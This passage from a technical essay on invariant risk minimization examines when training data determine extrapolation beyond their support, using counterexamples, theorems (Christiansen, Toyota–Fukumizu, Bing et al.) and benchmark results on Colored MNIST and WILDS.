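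The latent Gaussian model also has this problem, even though it assumes that the invariant features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, because it allows the function f that turns features into inputs to be any injective function. Suppose that there are two invariant features, z_c, and that the environmental features z_e lie strictly inside the balls in training. A second function can equal f when z_e is inside the balls and, when z_e is outside them, rotate z_c before applying f, by an angle that grows from 0 to 180 degrees with the distance from the balls. The rotation can be undone for each value of z_e, so the new function is also injective, and it is continuous if f is.

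Both functions give exactly the same training data. Far from the balls, though, an input that corresponds to z_c in one world corresponds to −z_c in the other. If μ_c has length 1 and σ_c = 1, the optimal invariant predictor of the original world is right on 84% of examples there and on 16% in the rotated world. So the training data do not determine what the optimal invariant predictor is outside the balls. In the photograph example, the rotated world would be one where cows look like camels at night and camels look like cows. We can dismiss this as absurd because of what we know about animals and light, but pictures taken by day cannot rule it out.

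Knowing that g is linear does not always help either. Christiansen and colleagues consider interventions on a variable that influences X through an unknown function, as the identity of a hospital might influence its scans. If that function may be any continuous one, the training data do not determine which inputs an unseen value of the variable will produce. Every linear predictor other than g can then have an arbitrarily large error. The causal function g keeps its usual error but is not worst-case optimal when there is hidden confounding, so the training distribution does not admit generalization.

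### Functions that the support determines

Extrapolation becomes possible if any two candidate functions that agree on the support agree everywhere. Under this condition, and again assuming that the training data determine g on the support, Christiansen and colleagues prove generalization to every well-behaved set of interventions, however far the new inputs are from the support.

Polynomials of a fixed degree satisfy the condition when the support is rich enough. For example, four points determine the four coefficients of a cubic in one variable. Weighted sums of any other fixed list of functions also satisfy it if the functions are linearly independent on the support, as do differentiable functions that continue in a straight line beyond the support. Christiansen's team built a method called NILE on this last class. It fits a flexible curve to the data using an instrumental variable and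 extends the curve linearly beyond the support.

The guarantee depends on the assumption being correct. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) gives the example of a straight line fitted to data from a quadratic function, where the best line is unique but wrong outside the training range. For y = x² on the interval from 0 to 1, the best line is x − 1/6, with a root-mean-square error of 0.07. At x = 10 it predicts 9.8 instead of 100. If the labels also have noise of variance 1, detecting the curvature at two standard errors takes about 700 examples.

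Sometimes two reasonable assumptions fit the same data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine function with its Taylor polynomial of degree 9, using training data between −π and π. The two differ by less than 0.007 there, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 12. The features the user gives the network determine which continuation it learns: periodic features lead to the sine, and powers of x lead to the polynomial. The paper also shows that for any finite training window, infinitely many processes agree inside the window to any chosen accuracy and disagree arbitrarily outside it.

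*ANGLE* (2026), which presents a method for predicting angles, uses a much larger class of functions that still satisfies the condition. Its extrapolation proof relies on the identity theorem, by which two analytic functions that agree on an interval agree on the whole connected region where both are analytic. Most familiar smooth formulas are analytic, so assuming that the functions are analytic looks mild.

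The identity theorem for analytic functions requires exact agreement. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree 20 stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, but exceeds 10¹¹ at x = 2. Adding a millionth of it to an analytic function changes that function by at most a millionth on the interval, but by more than 100,000 at x = 2. The exact IRM constraint differs from a small penalty in the same way, because an exact condition can single out one function when any tolerance would admit very different ones.

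### Functions of limited slope

A bound on the slope gives an approximate guarantee that does survive small errors. Suppose that the gradient of g is never longer than K, that the training data determine g on the support, and that no new input lies further than D from the support. If all the interventions remove confounding, every predictor that obeys the same slope limit and equals g on the support satisfies

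worst-case error − lowest possible worst-case error ≤ 4D²K².

The predictor and g are equal at the support point nearest to a new input, and each can change by at most KD between that point and the new input. They therefore differ by at most 2KD at the new input, and squaring this gives the bound.

With K = 1, the bound on excess error is 0.04 at distance 0.1, 1 at distance 0.5, and 100 at distance 5. If the noise has variance 1, the bound equals the noise variance at distance 0.5. The factor 4 covers the worst case, in which g rises and the predictor falls as steeply as each can. A predictor that repeats its value at the nearest point of the support is off by at most KD, so its excess error is at most D²K².

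The bounds get much weaker when hidden variables still influence the inputs. If at least one intervention removes confounding but others may not, the bound grows by 4DK√v, where v is the variance of the noise. For K = 1, v = 1 and a distance of D = 0.1, this raises it from 0.04 to 0.44. If all the interventions preserve confounding, the bound for the worst-case optimal predictor is 12D²K² + 32DK√v, or about 3.3 for the same values.

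Slope limits do little in the example with 396 environments, where the new points at −3.5u lie about 34 from the nearest ball. Suppose that the training data lie strictly inside the balls and that the input is the features themselves. Let t be the coordinate along u, cut off at 6 and −6, and let s rise from 0 at the surface of the balls to 1 at a distance of 30. A predictor with log-odds

2z_c + 2·s·t

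equals the optimal invariant predictor on all the training data, so it passes the exact IRM constraint. Its slope never exceeds 3.2, compared with 2 for the optimal invariant predictor. At −3.5u it is right on about 4% of examples. A slope limit that leaves the correct predictor moderate room to spare therefore also admits one that is nearly always wrong. The bound of Shui and colleagues for smooth feature maps, which also grows with the distance between environments, gives no protection at this range either.

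### A theorem for nonlinear IRM

The strongest positive result for IRM with nonlinear feature maps comes from Toyota and Fukumizu. They split the input into x₁ and x₂, which serve as the invariant and environmental features, and fix only the distribution of the label given x₁. The relation between x₂ and the label can be anything.

A feature map is invariant here if the label has the same conditional distribution given Φ(x) in each environment. With continuous feature maps and classifiers, every solution of the exact IRM problem has the lowest worst-case risk over the whole set of environments, provided that four conditions hold:

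- Every continuous feature map that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- The training data cover the whole space of x₁.
- The feature space has more dimensions than x₁, so that a feature map can keep all the information in x₁.
- The density of the label given x₁ is continuous.

This version is for squared error. For classification with cross-entropy loss, the fourth condition instead requires that at least two labels be possible at every value of x₁.

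The proof starts with the average label given x₁. This predictor has the lowest worst-case risk because the set of environments includes one where x₂ is pure noise, so using x₂ cannot help there.

The next step is to show that a map invariant across all environments cannot depend on x₂. If it did, Φ(x₁, a) would differ from Φ(x₁, b) for some x₁ and some values a and b of x₂. In a classification problem, one environment could fix x₁ at this value and set x₂ to a when the label is +1 and to b otherwise. A second environment could do the same with a and b exchanged. Examples with the feature value Φ(x₁, a) would then always have the label +1 in the first environment and never in the second, so Φ would not be invariant.

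Most of the result follows from the condition that invariance carries over from training, which makes every feature map that IRM may choose a function of x₁ alone. IRM is then ordinary risk minimization on x₁, and since the data cover all values of x₁, it finds the average label at each of them.

### What the carry-over condition demands

Suppose that the training data leave a gap, meaning an open set G of values of x₂ that no training environment produces. Let b(x₂) be the distance from x₂ to the nearest point outside G. This function is continuous, positive inside G and zero everywhere else. Now take the feature map

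Φ(x) = (x₁, b(x₂)).

On all the training data b is zero, so Φ outputs only x₁ and is invariant across the training environments. Inside the gap, its output carries some information about x₂. By the same argument with a and b exchanged, Φ is not invariant across all environments, so the carry-over condition fails. The condition on the number of dimensions guarantees room for this extra output.

The theorem's conclusion also fails. A classifier can use the second output in any continuous way, such as by adding a million times b(x₂) to its prediction. This classifier has the same training risk as one that ignores the output, so it solves the exact IRM problem equally well, but its errors in the gap are enormous. The smoothed version of the constructed predictor is a map of this kind.

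The result is the same if b depends on both parts of the input and is positive only on an open set of pairs (x₁, x₂). A missing combination is therefore as harmful as a missing value. If the training photographs include every animal and every landscape but no camel on snow, a feature map can reveal the landscape in photographs of camels on snow and in no others. The carry-over condition thus requires the training environments together to reach every region of the joint space, which makes the condition on coverage of x₁ redundant. In the example with 396 environments, the training data miss the space between the clusters.

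The sufficient conditions that Toyota and Fukumizu cite, from Arjovsky's team and others, for invariance to carry over from training to unseen inputs concern linear models. This fits the argument about gaps, because a linear map that is zero on the training data must also be zero in the gaps, unless the training data lie in a lower-dimensional subspace.

### Coverage is necessary but not sufficient

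Gaussian data have no gaps, strictly speaking, but the exact constraint can still admit a harmful feature map. Take one environmental feature with variance 1, equally common labels, and two training environments with μ_e = 1 and μ_e = −2. The link between z_e and the label reverses, which ought to make it easy for IRM to reject the feature. Let the feature map report whether z_e falls in the set

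A = values between 0 and 1.755, and values below −1.755.

In the environment with μ_e = 1, z_e falls in A for 62% of the examples with label +1 and 38% of those with label −1. The threshold 1.755 gives the same two percentages in the environment with μ_e = −2. The probability of each label given whether z_e is in A is therefore the same in both environments, so the map satisfies the exact constraint.

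Adding this report to the single invariant feature raises accuracy from 84.1% to 84.8% in both training environments and lowers the loss. The resulting predictor is therefore a better solution to the exact IRM problem than the optimal invariant predictor, even with infinite data and feature maps of any form. In a new environment with μ_e = 3, only 11% of the examples with label +1 fall in A, and accuracy drops to 78.8%. The drop is modest, but IRM was supposed to discard z_e entirely.

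More environments rule out this particular set, but not all such sets. Suppose there are finitely many training environments and the Gaussian centres μ_e and −μ_e are all different. The densities around these centres are then linearly independent. Lyapunov's convexity theorem, which concerns the values that several measures can take together on one set, then implies that for some δ > 0 there is a set A that contains z_e with probability 1/2 + δ for label +1 and 1/2 − δ for label −1 in every training environment. This covers the example with 396 environments, where the exact constraint prevents linear maps from using z_e.

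These sets are likely to become more intricate as environments are added, and δ may become tiny, so a trained network would probably not find them. Toyota and Fukumizu also allow only continuous maps, and a map that indicates membership in A is discontinuous. However, replacing the jumps with steep ramps makes the two environments match to any desired accuracy, and a finite sample cannot reveal the difference.

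Counting training environments works for linear maps because they have few parameters, but an unrestricted feature map can always have more parameters than there are environments. Feature coverage and limits on complexity therefore address different problems. When the training data cover the feature space, the map cannot behave differently in any region without affecting its fit to those data. Limiting the map's complexity prevents it from combining unstable features into one that only appears stable.

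### Unlimited interventions

*Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) studies a model with hidden causal variables Z. The learner sees inputs X = f(Z), where f is an unknown injective function, and a label Y = g(Z) + noise. The paper's best case, which indicates what invariance could achieve if environments were not scarce, has an environment for every possible value of Z. In each environment, an intervention fixes all of Z at that value.

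The predictor with the lowest worst-case error is then unique on every input that f can produce, where it equals h(x) = g(f⁻¹(x)). The proof takes any other predictor and finds an input where it differs from h. Some environment fixes Z at the value that produces this input, so the other predictor's error in that environment exceeds the noise variance, which is the error of h in every environment.

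The argument also shows that if interventions reach only part of the space, a predictor that equals h on that part has the same error as h in every environment they produce, whatever it does elsewhere. Unlimited interventions succeed because they cover the whole space.

Even then, invariance does not identify Z. For any invertible function Ψ of the hidden variables, a learner that recovers Ψ(Z) instead of Z and applies Ψ⁻¹ before g gets the same predictor. Bing and colleagues show that assuming a linear g does not identify Z either. If Y depends only on the first of two hidden variables, replacing the second by its cube leaves g linear and every prediction unchanged.

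As they point out, this ambiguity does not harm prediction, because only the composed predictor matters. But it limits what one can infer from a successful IRM model. Good performance in every environment would show that the predictor as a whole is right, but not that its internal features correspond to the real causes.

They also stress that only a finite set of environments is available in practice. Generalizing from these is extrapolation, and they cite Christiansen's result that it requires strong assumptions about the functions involved. Assuming that g is linear is not enough, because g(f⁻¹(x)) is generally nonlinear when f is. They propose assuming that f is linear too, arguing that several other methods recover hidden variables up to a linear mixture and could provide the starting point.

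### Newer theorems and the assumptions they add

Data alone cannot determine how to extrapolate, so more recent work has sought assumptions weaker than full linearity. The theorems differ mainly in what they assume about how the parts of a problem combine.

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) considers training data that vary one input at a time, with the others held at zero, and test data that vary all the inputs together. Without an assumption, the training data cannot determine the response on the test data, because the function x₁x₂ is zero on all such training data and so cannot be distinguished from no effect. The theorems assume that the response consists of ridge functions, each a nonlinear function of one weighted sum of the inputs, and that the noise enters inside these functions. Because of the noise, the whole distribution of the response, not just its average,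 carries information about the weights.

*Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) studies how to predict the effects of new perturbations. It assumes that each perturbation shifts hidden variables by an amount that is linear in its description, such as a list of doses, and that an unknown nonlinear function turns the hidden variables into measurements. The theorem guarantees a unique prediction for any perturbation whose difference from a training perturbation is a linear combination of the differences between training perturbations. For example, data on untreated samples and on two separate treatments would determine the effect of both treatments together, even if the combination produces measurements unlike any in training. The guarantee does not extend easily to arbitrary shifts. The paper gives an example where the hidden variables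 can be identified from the data but extrapolation still fails.

*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the setting closest to the cows and camels example. An input depends on an invariant part c, which determines the label, and on a changing part s. The learner has labeled data from a single source and one unlabeled example whose s lies outside the training support, and must identify that example's c. The paper proves that this is possible in two situations.

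If s can affect every pixel, as a change of camera angle does, the assumptions are that c takes only finitely many values, that images with different c remain clearly separate, and that the new s is close to the training support. For example, a cat seen from the side still looks more like a cat than a lion, but a cat seen from behind may not. If s affects only a limited part of the image, as a change of background does, the new s can be arbitrarily far from the training support. For example, a cow is still recognizable when the background is the moon.

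Each set of assumptions rules out the rotated world, where environmental features far from the training data change how the invariant features appear. With sparse influence, some pixels depend only on the animal, so what a model learns about them in training holds against any background. The training data therefore don't need to cover every background, and can be much less extensive than the carry-over condition requires.

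However, the learner must build the assumption into its model. Kong and colleagues assume that the estimated model obeys the same conditions as the true process, including the limit on how much of the image s may affect. To apply this in training, they add sparsity constraints to an existing technique that adapts a model to each test example. The IRM objective has no such constraint, so it still allows a feature map in which the background alters how the animal is represented only when that background is unfamiliar.

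## Experiments with trained models

An experiment can show whether gradient descent learns something like the constructed predictor only if it tests the trained model on inputs outside the region the training data cover, or inspects the learned function there. Most published experiments on IRM instead break or reverse a correlation between features whose values all occur in training. These experiments test whether the penalty removes an unstable feature at all, which has to work before the main worry becomes a predictor that changes its rule outside the training region.

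### A linear control

A linear predictor cannot follow one rule within the training data and another outside it. Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated the linear case with three invariant features, six environmental features and equally common labels. They chose the parameters so that the invariant features alone give 71.9% accuracy, while the environmental features allow 99.8% in familiar environments. For each of five runs, they drew new environmental means from the same Gaussian distribution. They then tested on further environments from that distribution, first unchanged and then with the signs of the environmental means reversed.

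With up to six training environments, IRM did about as well as ERM in both tests, very well without the reversal and very badly with it. With more than six, its accuracy under reversal rose sharply towards that of the optimal invariant predictor, as the linear threshold theorem predicts. A few runs with exactly six environments found the invariant solution, although the IRM problem then has a better solution that uses the environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues conjecture that this better solution is a single point with six environments and a subspace with fewer, and that an optimizer can easily miss a single point.

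Training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless λ and the learning rate were tuned carefully, though one setting eventually worked reasonably well in all five runs. Tuning was probably hard because of the gap in loss between the two predictors. A well-calibrated predictor that is right 99.8% of the time has a logistic loss of roughly 0.005, against 0.55 for one that is right 71.9% of the time. Like the linear rule in the worked example, the more accurate predictor has almost no penalty, so only a very large λ can outweigh this gap. The simulation shows that training can reach the solution the theory predicts, but it is weaker evidence that a user with no reversed data to check against would reach it.

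### A regression task on a plane

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with only two inputs, so the learned function can be plotted. The label is Y = sin(X₁) + 1, which makes X₂ irrelevant, and each of the two training environments fills an ellipse in the plane. Their X₁ values overlap only between −2 and 2. The invariance requirement, that predictions not change with X₂, applies only in this range. The predictions of IRMv1 and V-REx did change with X₂ there, while those of PAIR, the paper's proposed method, hardly did.

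PAIR has three objectives: the average loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty. It first trains on the loss alone, then reweights the three objectives at every step to approach a balance that the user sets in advance, typically 1:10¹⁰:10¹². PAIR includes the V-REx penalty because, on some of the two-bit tasks of Kamath and colleagues, IRMv1 selects a predictor that uses the unstable bit. Chen and colleagues prove that also requiring equal risks removes such solutions in all tasks of this family.

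This proof does not explain the result on the plane, where the label is an exact function of X₁. There, sin(X₁) + 1 has zero loss and hence zero penalties, and so does a function that matches it on the two ellipses and follows X₂ everywhere else. The two functions have the same value on every objective PAIR uses, just as the constructed predictor and the optimal invariant predictor do when the data stay inside the balls. PAIR's advantage must therefore come from the path training took, or from fits that were still imperfect when training stopped. This means that the optimizer can affect what networks do off the training data even when the objectives do not distinguish between two functions, though the evidence is from a single task with two inputs.

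### Networks that shrink their output

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* compares methods on three image datasets with a known unstable feature. In one, each image is two superimposed waves, and the label depends on an angle. The coarse wave has the label's angle 75% of the time in every environment and a random angle otherwise. The fine wave has the label's angle 100% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, and a random angle in the test environment. Another dataset is the usual Colored MNIST. The third is a variant of it in which the digit's shape agrees with the label for 90% of images, while the colour agrees for 100% and 80% in training and 10% in the test.

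The paper trains IRMv1 in two ways. The first adds the penalty with a weight of 10,000. The second, the augmented Lagrangian method, also adds a term that grows for as long as the constraint is violated, so a moderate penalty weight is enough. The paper's own method, MRI-v1, requires the average of output times label to be the same in all environments. As a reference for what is achievable, the paper also trains an "oracle", which is ERM on data in which the unstable feature is random. The table gives accuracy in training and in the test environment, averaged over ten initializations.

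| Method | Waves | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 86% → 86% | 74% → 74% | 94% → 94% |
| ERM | 95% → 50% | 85% → 10% | 94% → 80% |
| IRMv1, large penalty | 52% → 52% | 73% → 23% | 60% → 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 79% → 77% | 64% → 66% | 93% → 91% |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 86% → 86% | 66% → 65% | 93% → 90% |

With the large penalty, IRMv1 has a loss of 0.69 on all three datasets, in both training and test. This is ln 2, the loss of a predictor that always outputs zero and so satisfies the constraint trivially. The paper describes these networks as zero predictors that perform equally poorly everywhere, but their accuracies on the usual Colored MNIST don't fit that description. They average 73% in training and 23% in the test, with a wide spread between runs, so in many runs the signs of the tiny outputs still followed the colour. The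 networks in those runs nearly satisfied the penalty by shrinking their outputs, while still relying on the unstable feature and without changing their rule outside the training data.

Accuracy can also miss a predictor's reliance on colour. On the variant of Colored MNIST, the better version of IRMv1 is as accurate as MRI-v1, but its loss rises from 0.17 in training to 0.47 in testing, while that of MRI-v1 rises from 0.25 to 0.29. If a predictor uses only the digit's class and the colour, and gives the digit more weight, it always gives the same answer as it would from the digit alone, so its accuracy does not show how much weight it still gives the colour.

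For the regression version of the wave task, the paper calculates that only four linear predictors satisfy the scalar constraint exactly in both training environments. One outputs zero, and one is the invariant predictor, with a weight of 0.75 on the coarse wave. Another has weights of 0.67 on the coarse wave and 0.24 on the fine one. Its training loss is 0.29, against 0.44 for the invariant predictor, so it scores better on the IRMv1 objective. Its loss in the test environment is 0.50. A network trained on the images with the augmented Lagrangian method had a training loss of 0.23 and a test loss of 0.62, which suggests that it relied on the fine wave more than this linear predictor does.

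All of these failures happen on the kinds of inputs that can occur in training, which can include every combination of coarse and fine angles and every combination of digit and colour. The likely causes are the scalar form of the penalty and the difficulty of optimizing it.

The same paper also tested photographs, where the environments overlap much less. It used two-class versions of VLCS (birds against people) and Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife pictures from camera traps (opossums against raccoons). On unseen environments, ERM scored 75% on VLCS and 39% on Terra Incognita, IRMv1 74% and 38%, and MRI-v1 71% and 36%. Both methods need overlap between environments, and the paper attributes the results to the lack of it. That agrees with the theory, but it isn't the only possible explanation. The network was LeNet, a small architecture from the 1990s, the images were only 64 by 64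 pixels, and all three methods scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on Terra Incognita.

### Benchmarks against ERM

The best-known comparison is DomainBed, a test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2020. It gives each method the same networks and tuning budget. According to Chen and colleagues, it showed that many methods designed to generalize to new environments could not beat carefully tuned ERM.

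Chen and colleagues later compared methods on six datasets from WILDS, a collection of shifts that occur in real data. The table gives the results for ERM, two invariance penalties and PAIR, and higher scores are better throughout.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tumours in tissue slides (accuracy) | 70.3 | 64.2 | 71.5 | 74.0 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments (accuracy in the worst group) | 56.0 | 66.3 | 64.9 | 75.2 |
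| FMoW, satellite images (accuracy in the worst region) | 32.3 | 30.0 | 27.2 | 35.5 |
| iWildCam, camera traps (macro F1) | 30.8 | 15.1 | 27.6 | 27.9 |
| PovertyMap, wealth from satellite images (worst correlation) | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| RxRx1, images of treated cells (accuracy) | 29.9 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 28.8 |

IRMv1 outperforms ERM on one of six datasets and has the worst average rank of the nine methods compared. PAIR has the best average rank, but it does worse than ERM on iWildCam and RxRx1, and the differences on Camelyon17 are smaller than the spread between runs. LISA, which augments the training data and has no invariance penalty, has the second-best average rank.

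IRMv1 wins only on CivilComments, where the groups of comments in the test set also occur in training. The test sets of the other five datasets contain new hospitals, years, camera sites, countries or laboratory batches. One would expect this pattern if invariance penalties help only on inputs that the training data cover. But six datasets with different networks and measures can't establish this explanation, and V-REx is a slight exception to the pattern on Camelyon17.

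The way hyperparameters are chosen can matter more than the method. Using the evaluation of Arjovsky and colleagues on standard Colored MNIST, Chen and colleagues report 67.3% accuracy for IRMv1 in the environment with reversed colours. Under the DomainBed protocol, with hyperparameters chosen by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, IRMv1 scores 9.9% there and ERM scores 10.0%. Using colour always improves accuracy on data from the training environments, so this selection method favours models that use it.

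Chen and colleagues therefore propose choosing models by both their loss and their invariance penalties. This raises IRMv1's accuracy on the reversed colours from 9.9% to 24.2%, which is still far below chance. On the full Terra Incognita dataset, it raises accuracy at the worst location from 35.6% to 37.0% but lowers the average over the four locations from 44.9% to 41.1%. ERM averages 46.4%. This selection rule could not detect the constructed predictor, because it uses only data from the training environments.

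A bad score in such a benchmark can result from too few environments, a penalty that is too weak, the penalty's scalar form, poor optimization, or a rule that changes on unfamiliar inputs. Overfitting is another possible cause, and it also makes the penalty small. Lin and colleagues (2022) found that IRM overfits easily in large networks. The final accuracy doesn't distinguish between these causes.

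### When relying on a shortcut does no harm

A good score is ambiguous too. Li (2026) proves this in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* for logistic regression with weight decay on two inputs, each +1 or −1. One input is invariant, and its correlation with the label is γ in every environment. The other is a shortcut, Li's term for an environmental feature.

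If the invariant input is always right (γ = 1) and the shortcut has a positive but imperfect average correlation in training, the shortcut gets a positive weight. This weight is smaller than the invariant input's, so the predictor makes no errors in any environment. If γ is below 1 and the shortcut's average correlation in training exceeds γ, the trained predictor's output always matches the shortcut. In a new environment, the predictor then does worse than the invariant input if the shortcut's correlation there is below γ, and worse than chance if it is negative.

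In Li's simulation γ is 0.55 and the shortcut's average correlation in training is 0.80, so the invariant input is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%. In a new environment where the correlation is 0.70, the shortcut rule is right 85% of the time, so it would score higher than the invariant predictor on a benchmark that contained only that environment. Where the correlation is −0.30, the same rule is right 35% of the time.

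Li trains no network and applies no invariance penalty, and all four combinations of inputs occur in training, so the model does not cover unfamiliar inputs. But the same reasoning applies to such inputs. In the worked example, the constructed predictor's change of rule would improve its score on a test in the new environment at +3.5u.

### What the penalty does to a shortcut's weight

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, ask how the weight of a shortcut changes as the strength of a penalty grows. They borrow the mathematics from Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how magnetism sets in as a material cools. In the simplest case the predictor has one feature X, and its weight is a product β = wθ, where w belongs to the feature map and θ to the classifier. With squared loss (halved) and a weight decay of μ/2 on w² + θ², the smallest weight decay that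 allows a weight of β is μ|β|. For positive β the objective without any invariance penalty is then

−(a − μ)β + (m/2)β² + a constant,

where a is the average of XY and m the average of X². The feature gets a nonzero weight only if a exceeds μ.

Some penalties raise this threshold. One that penalizes differences between the environments' average features adds λγw²/2 to the objective, where γ now measures how much the feature's mean varies between environments. Wang and colleagues prove that the weight then becomes exactly zero at λ = (a²/μ − μ)/γ, which is 1.05 for a = 0.5, μ = 0.2 and γ = 1.

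The IRMv1 penalty is the average over environments of (a_e β − m_e β²)², where a_e and m_e are the values of a and m in environment e. Near β = 0 the penalty grows like β², so its slope at zero is zero. The objective therefore still falls at the rate a − μ as β moves away from zero, and no finite λ removes the shortcut completely.

Working this out for the four environments in one of their experiments (a = 0.5 and m = 1.54 on average, μ = 0.2) gives the weights that minimize the objective:

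| λ | 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut weight | 0.195 | 0.18 | 0.066 | 0.005 |

The weight stays almost constant for small λ, drops by nearly two thirds between λ = 5 and λ = 10, and then shrinks in proportion to 1/λ. It changes little at first because these environments are fairly alike, which keeps the penalty small near the ERM weight, as in the regression problem of Arjovsky and colleagues.

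With λ = 100, the penalty creates a second, worse minimum at a shortcut weight of about 0.28. ERM without weight decay gives the shortcut a weight of 0.32. If the penalty is added only after this ERM training, gradient descent lowers the weight only to about 0.29, even though a weight near 0.01 has a much lower objective. This may partly explain why the results of IRMv1 depend so heavily on how long one trains with the plain loss first, as Chen and colleagues found.

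Wang and colleagues then trained networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The qualitative predictions held for one, two and three hidden layers. Penalties that act at second order suppressed the shortcut at a finite strength. Penalties that start at fourth order, such as V-REx when its risks are equal at zero weight, shrank it gradually. The paths for IRMv1 were not monotonic.

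The paper's measure of reliance on the shortcut is more useful here than accuracy. It is the average size of the derivative of the prediction with respect to the shortcut input, taken on the test data. The test reverses the shortcut's link to the label and also moves the shortcut's mean beyond the training range. By the published formula, three of the four clusters of test points still fall among the training values of the shortcut. The fourth, a quarter of the test data, lies outside the training region. It is centred at −3.4, while the lowest training cluster is centred at −1.7 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Because the measure averages over all the test points, a network that relies a little on the shortcut everywhere could get the same value as one that relies on it only outside the training region.

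In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues used MNIST digits with a bright patch in one corner as the shortcut and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The patch was a good clue to the label in training but misleading in the test. To measure directly how much the network relied on the patch, they fed it each test digit with and without the patch and measured how much the output changed. They scored predictions by AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher output than a random negative one.

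When all four training environments contained the same digit images, V-REx cut the response to the patch to 0.6% of its value under ERM and raised the AUC on the reversed test from 0.215 to 0.735. Knowing the digit perfectly would give 0.75. When the environments contained different but carefully matched images, V-REx at the reported strength left 9% of the response, and the test AUC was only 0.545. The network still recognized the digits well, but its outputs for different digits had moved closer together, so the small remaining response to the patch was enough to reorder them. Even with identical images, IRMv1 began to lose its ability to recognize digits earlier than several of the other methods. Real environments resemble the setting with different images, since different hospitals scan different patients.

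The patch appears in training both present and absent, with all ten digits, so this careful experiment, like Colored MNIST, tests only familiar inputs.

### Would gradient training build the switch?

None of these studies looked for the constructed predictor in a trained network, so one can only reason from how networks compute and learn.

Representing the switch is easy. Take the example with 396 training environments and let the input be the features themselves. Each training example has some v_i coordinate near 50 or −50, and the new environment at −3.5u has none. A first layer with 198 ReLU units can measure by how much each v_i coordinate exceeds 30 in either direction. Call the sum of these excesses s. It is about 20 on the training data and zero in the new environment. A second layer then needs only two more units for the switch, which compute

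ReLU(6.1t − 5s) and ReLU(−6.1t − 5s),

where t is the coordinate along u and 6.1 is its ERM weight. On training examples 5s is about 100 and 6.1t practically never exceeds 55 in size, so both units output zero. In the new environment s is zero and the difference between the two units is 6.1t, the ERM rule. With a few more units to pass on t and the invariant feature, this network matches every figure that the worked example gives for the constructed predictor.

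But gradient descent does not lead to these two units. A ReLU unit gets no gradient from an example for which it is off. These two units are off for practically every training example, so neither the loss nor the penalty moves their weights from their initial values. Weight decay only shrinks the weights, so nothing in training would give such a unit the ERM weight of 6.1.

The weight on t could be left over from an earlier phase of training. Users of IRM commonly train with the plain loss first and add the penalty later, as PAIR also does. In the first phase, the network learns to use t through units that are active on the training data. Once the penalty is added, gradient descent can reduce the weight on t, which gives a predictor that ignores t everywhere. It can also produce the switch by using the v_i coordinates to turn the units off on the training data. The gradient then vanishes,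 and the weight on t stays where it was. Which outcome dominates would depend on the architecture, the learning rate and the strength of the weight decay, which slowly shrinks weights that no gradient maintains. This mechanism is a conjecture and would need testing.

Theory on how networks extrapolate gives limited help. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Xu and colleagues that an infinitely wide two-layer network extrapolates linear functions correctly when the training data are diverse enough. In the worked example, the log-odds of the optimal invariant predictor are linear in the features, so if training settled on that function inside the balls, the result would make a straight continuation outside them more plausible than a sudden change. However, the result covers networks that fit a linear function, not networks that balance a loss against an invariance penalty. The inputs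 are also usually not the features themselves. For photographs, the function from pixels to the shape of an animal is far from linear.

A finite ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so along any straight line it eventually stays on one of them. This does not rule out the switch either, because the constructed predictor is also linear outside the balls. The data inside the balls do not determine whether the slope along u outside them is 0 or 6.1.

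A linear rule that uses u everywhere is a simpler alternative to the constructed predictor. In the worked example, it has a lower penalized objective unless λ is enormous, and gradient descent finds linear rules easily. A network trained on that example with an ordinary λ would most likely just use u, as IRM fell back to the ERM solution in the linear simulation. Training could plausibly produce the constructed predictor only when the penalty is strong enough to exclude the linear rule.

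A good experiment would be to train networks on the example's 396 environments with IRM at several strengths, both from scratch and after a phase of ERM, and then measure the derivative of the log-odds with respect to t on the training data and in the new environment at −3.5u. The derivative would be near 0 in both for a network that has learned the invariant rule, and about 6 in both for one that follows the ERM rule. For the constructed predictor, it would be 0 on the training data and 6 in the new environment.
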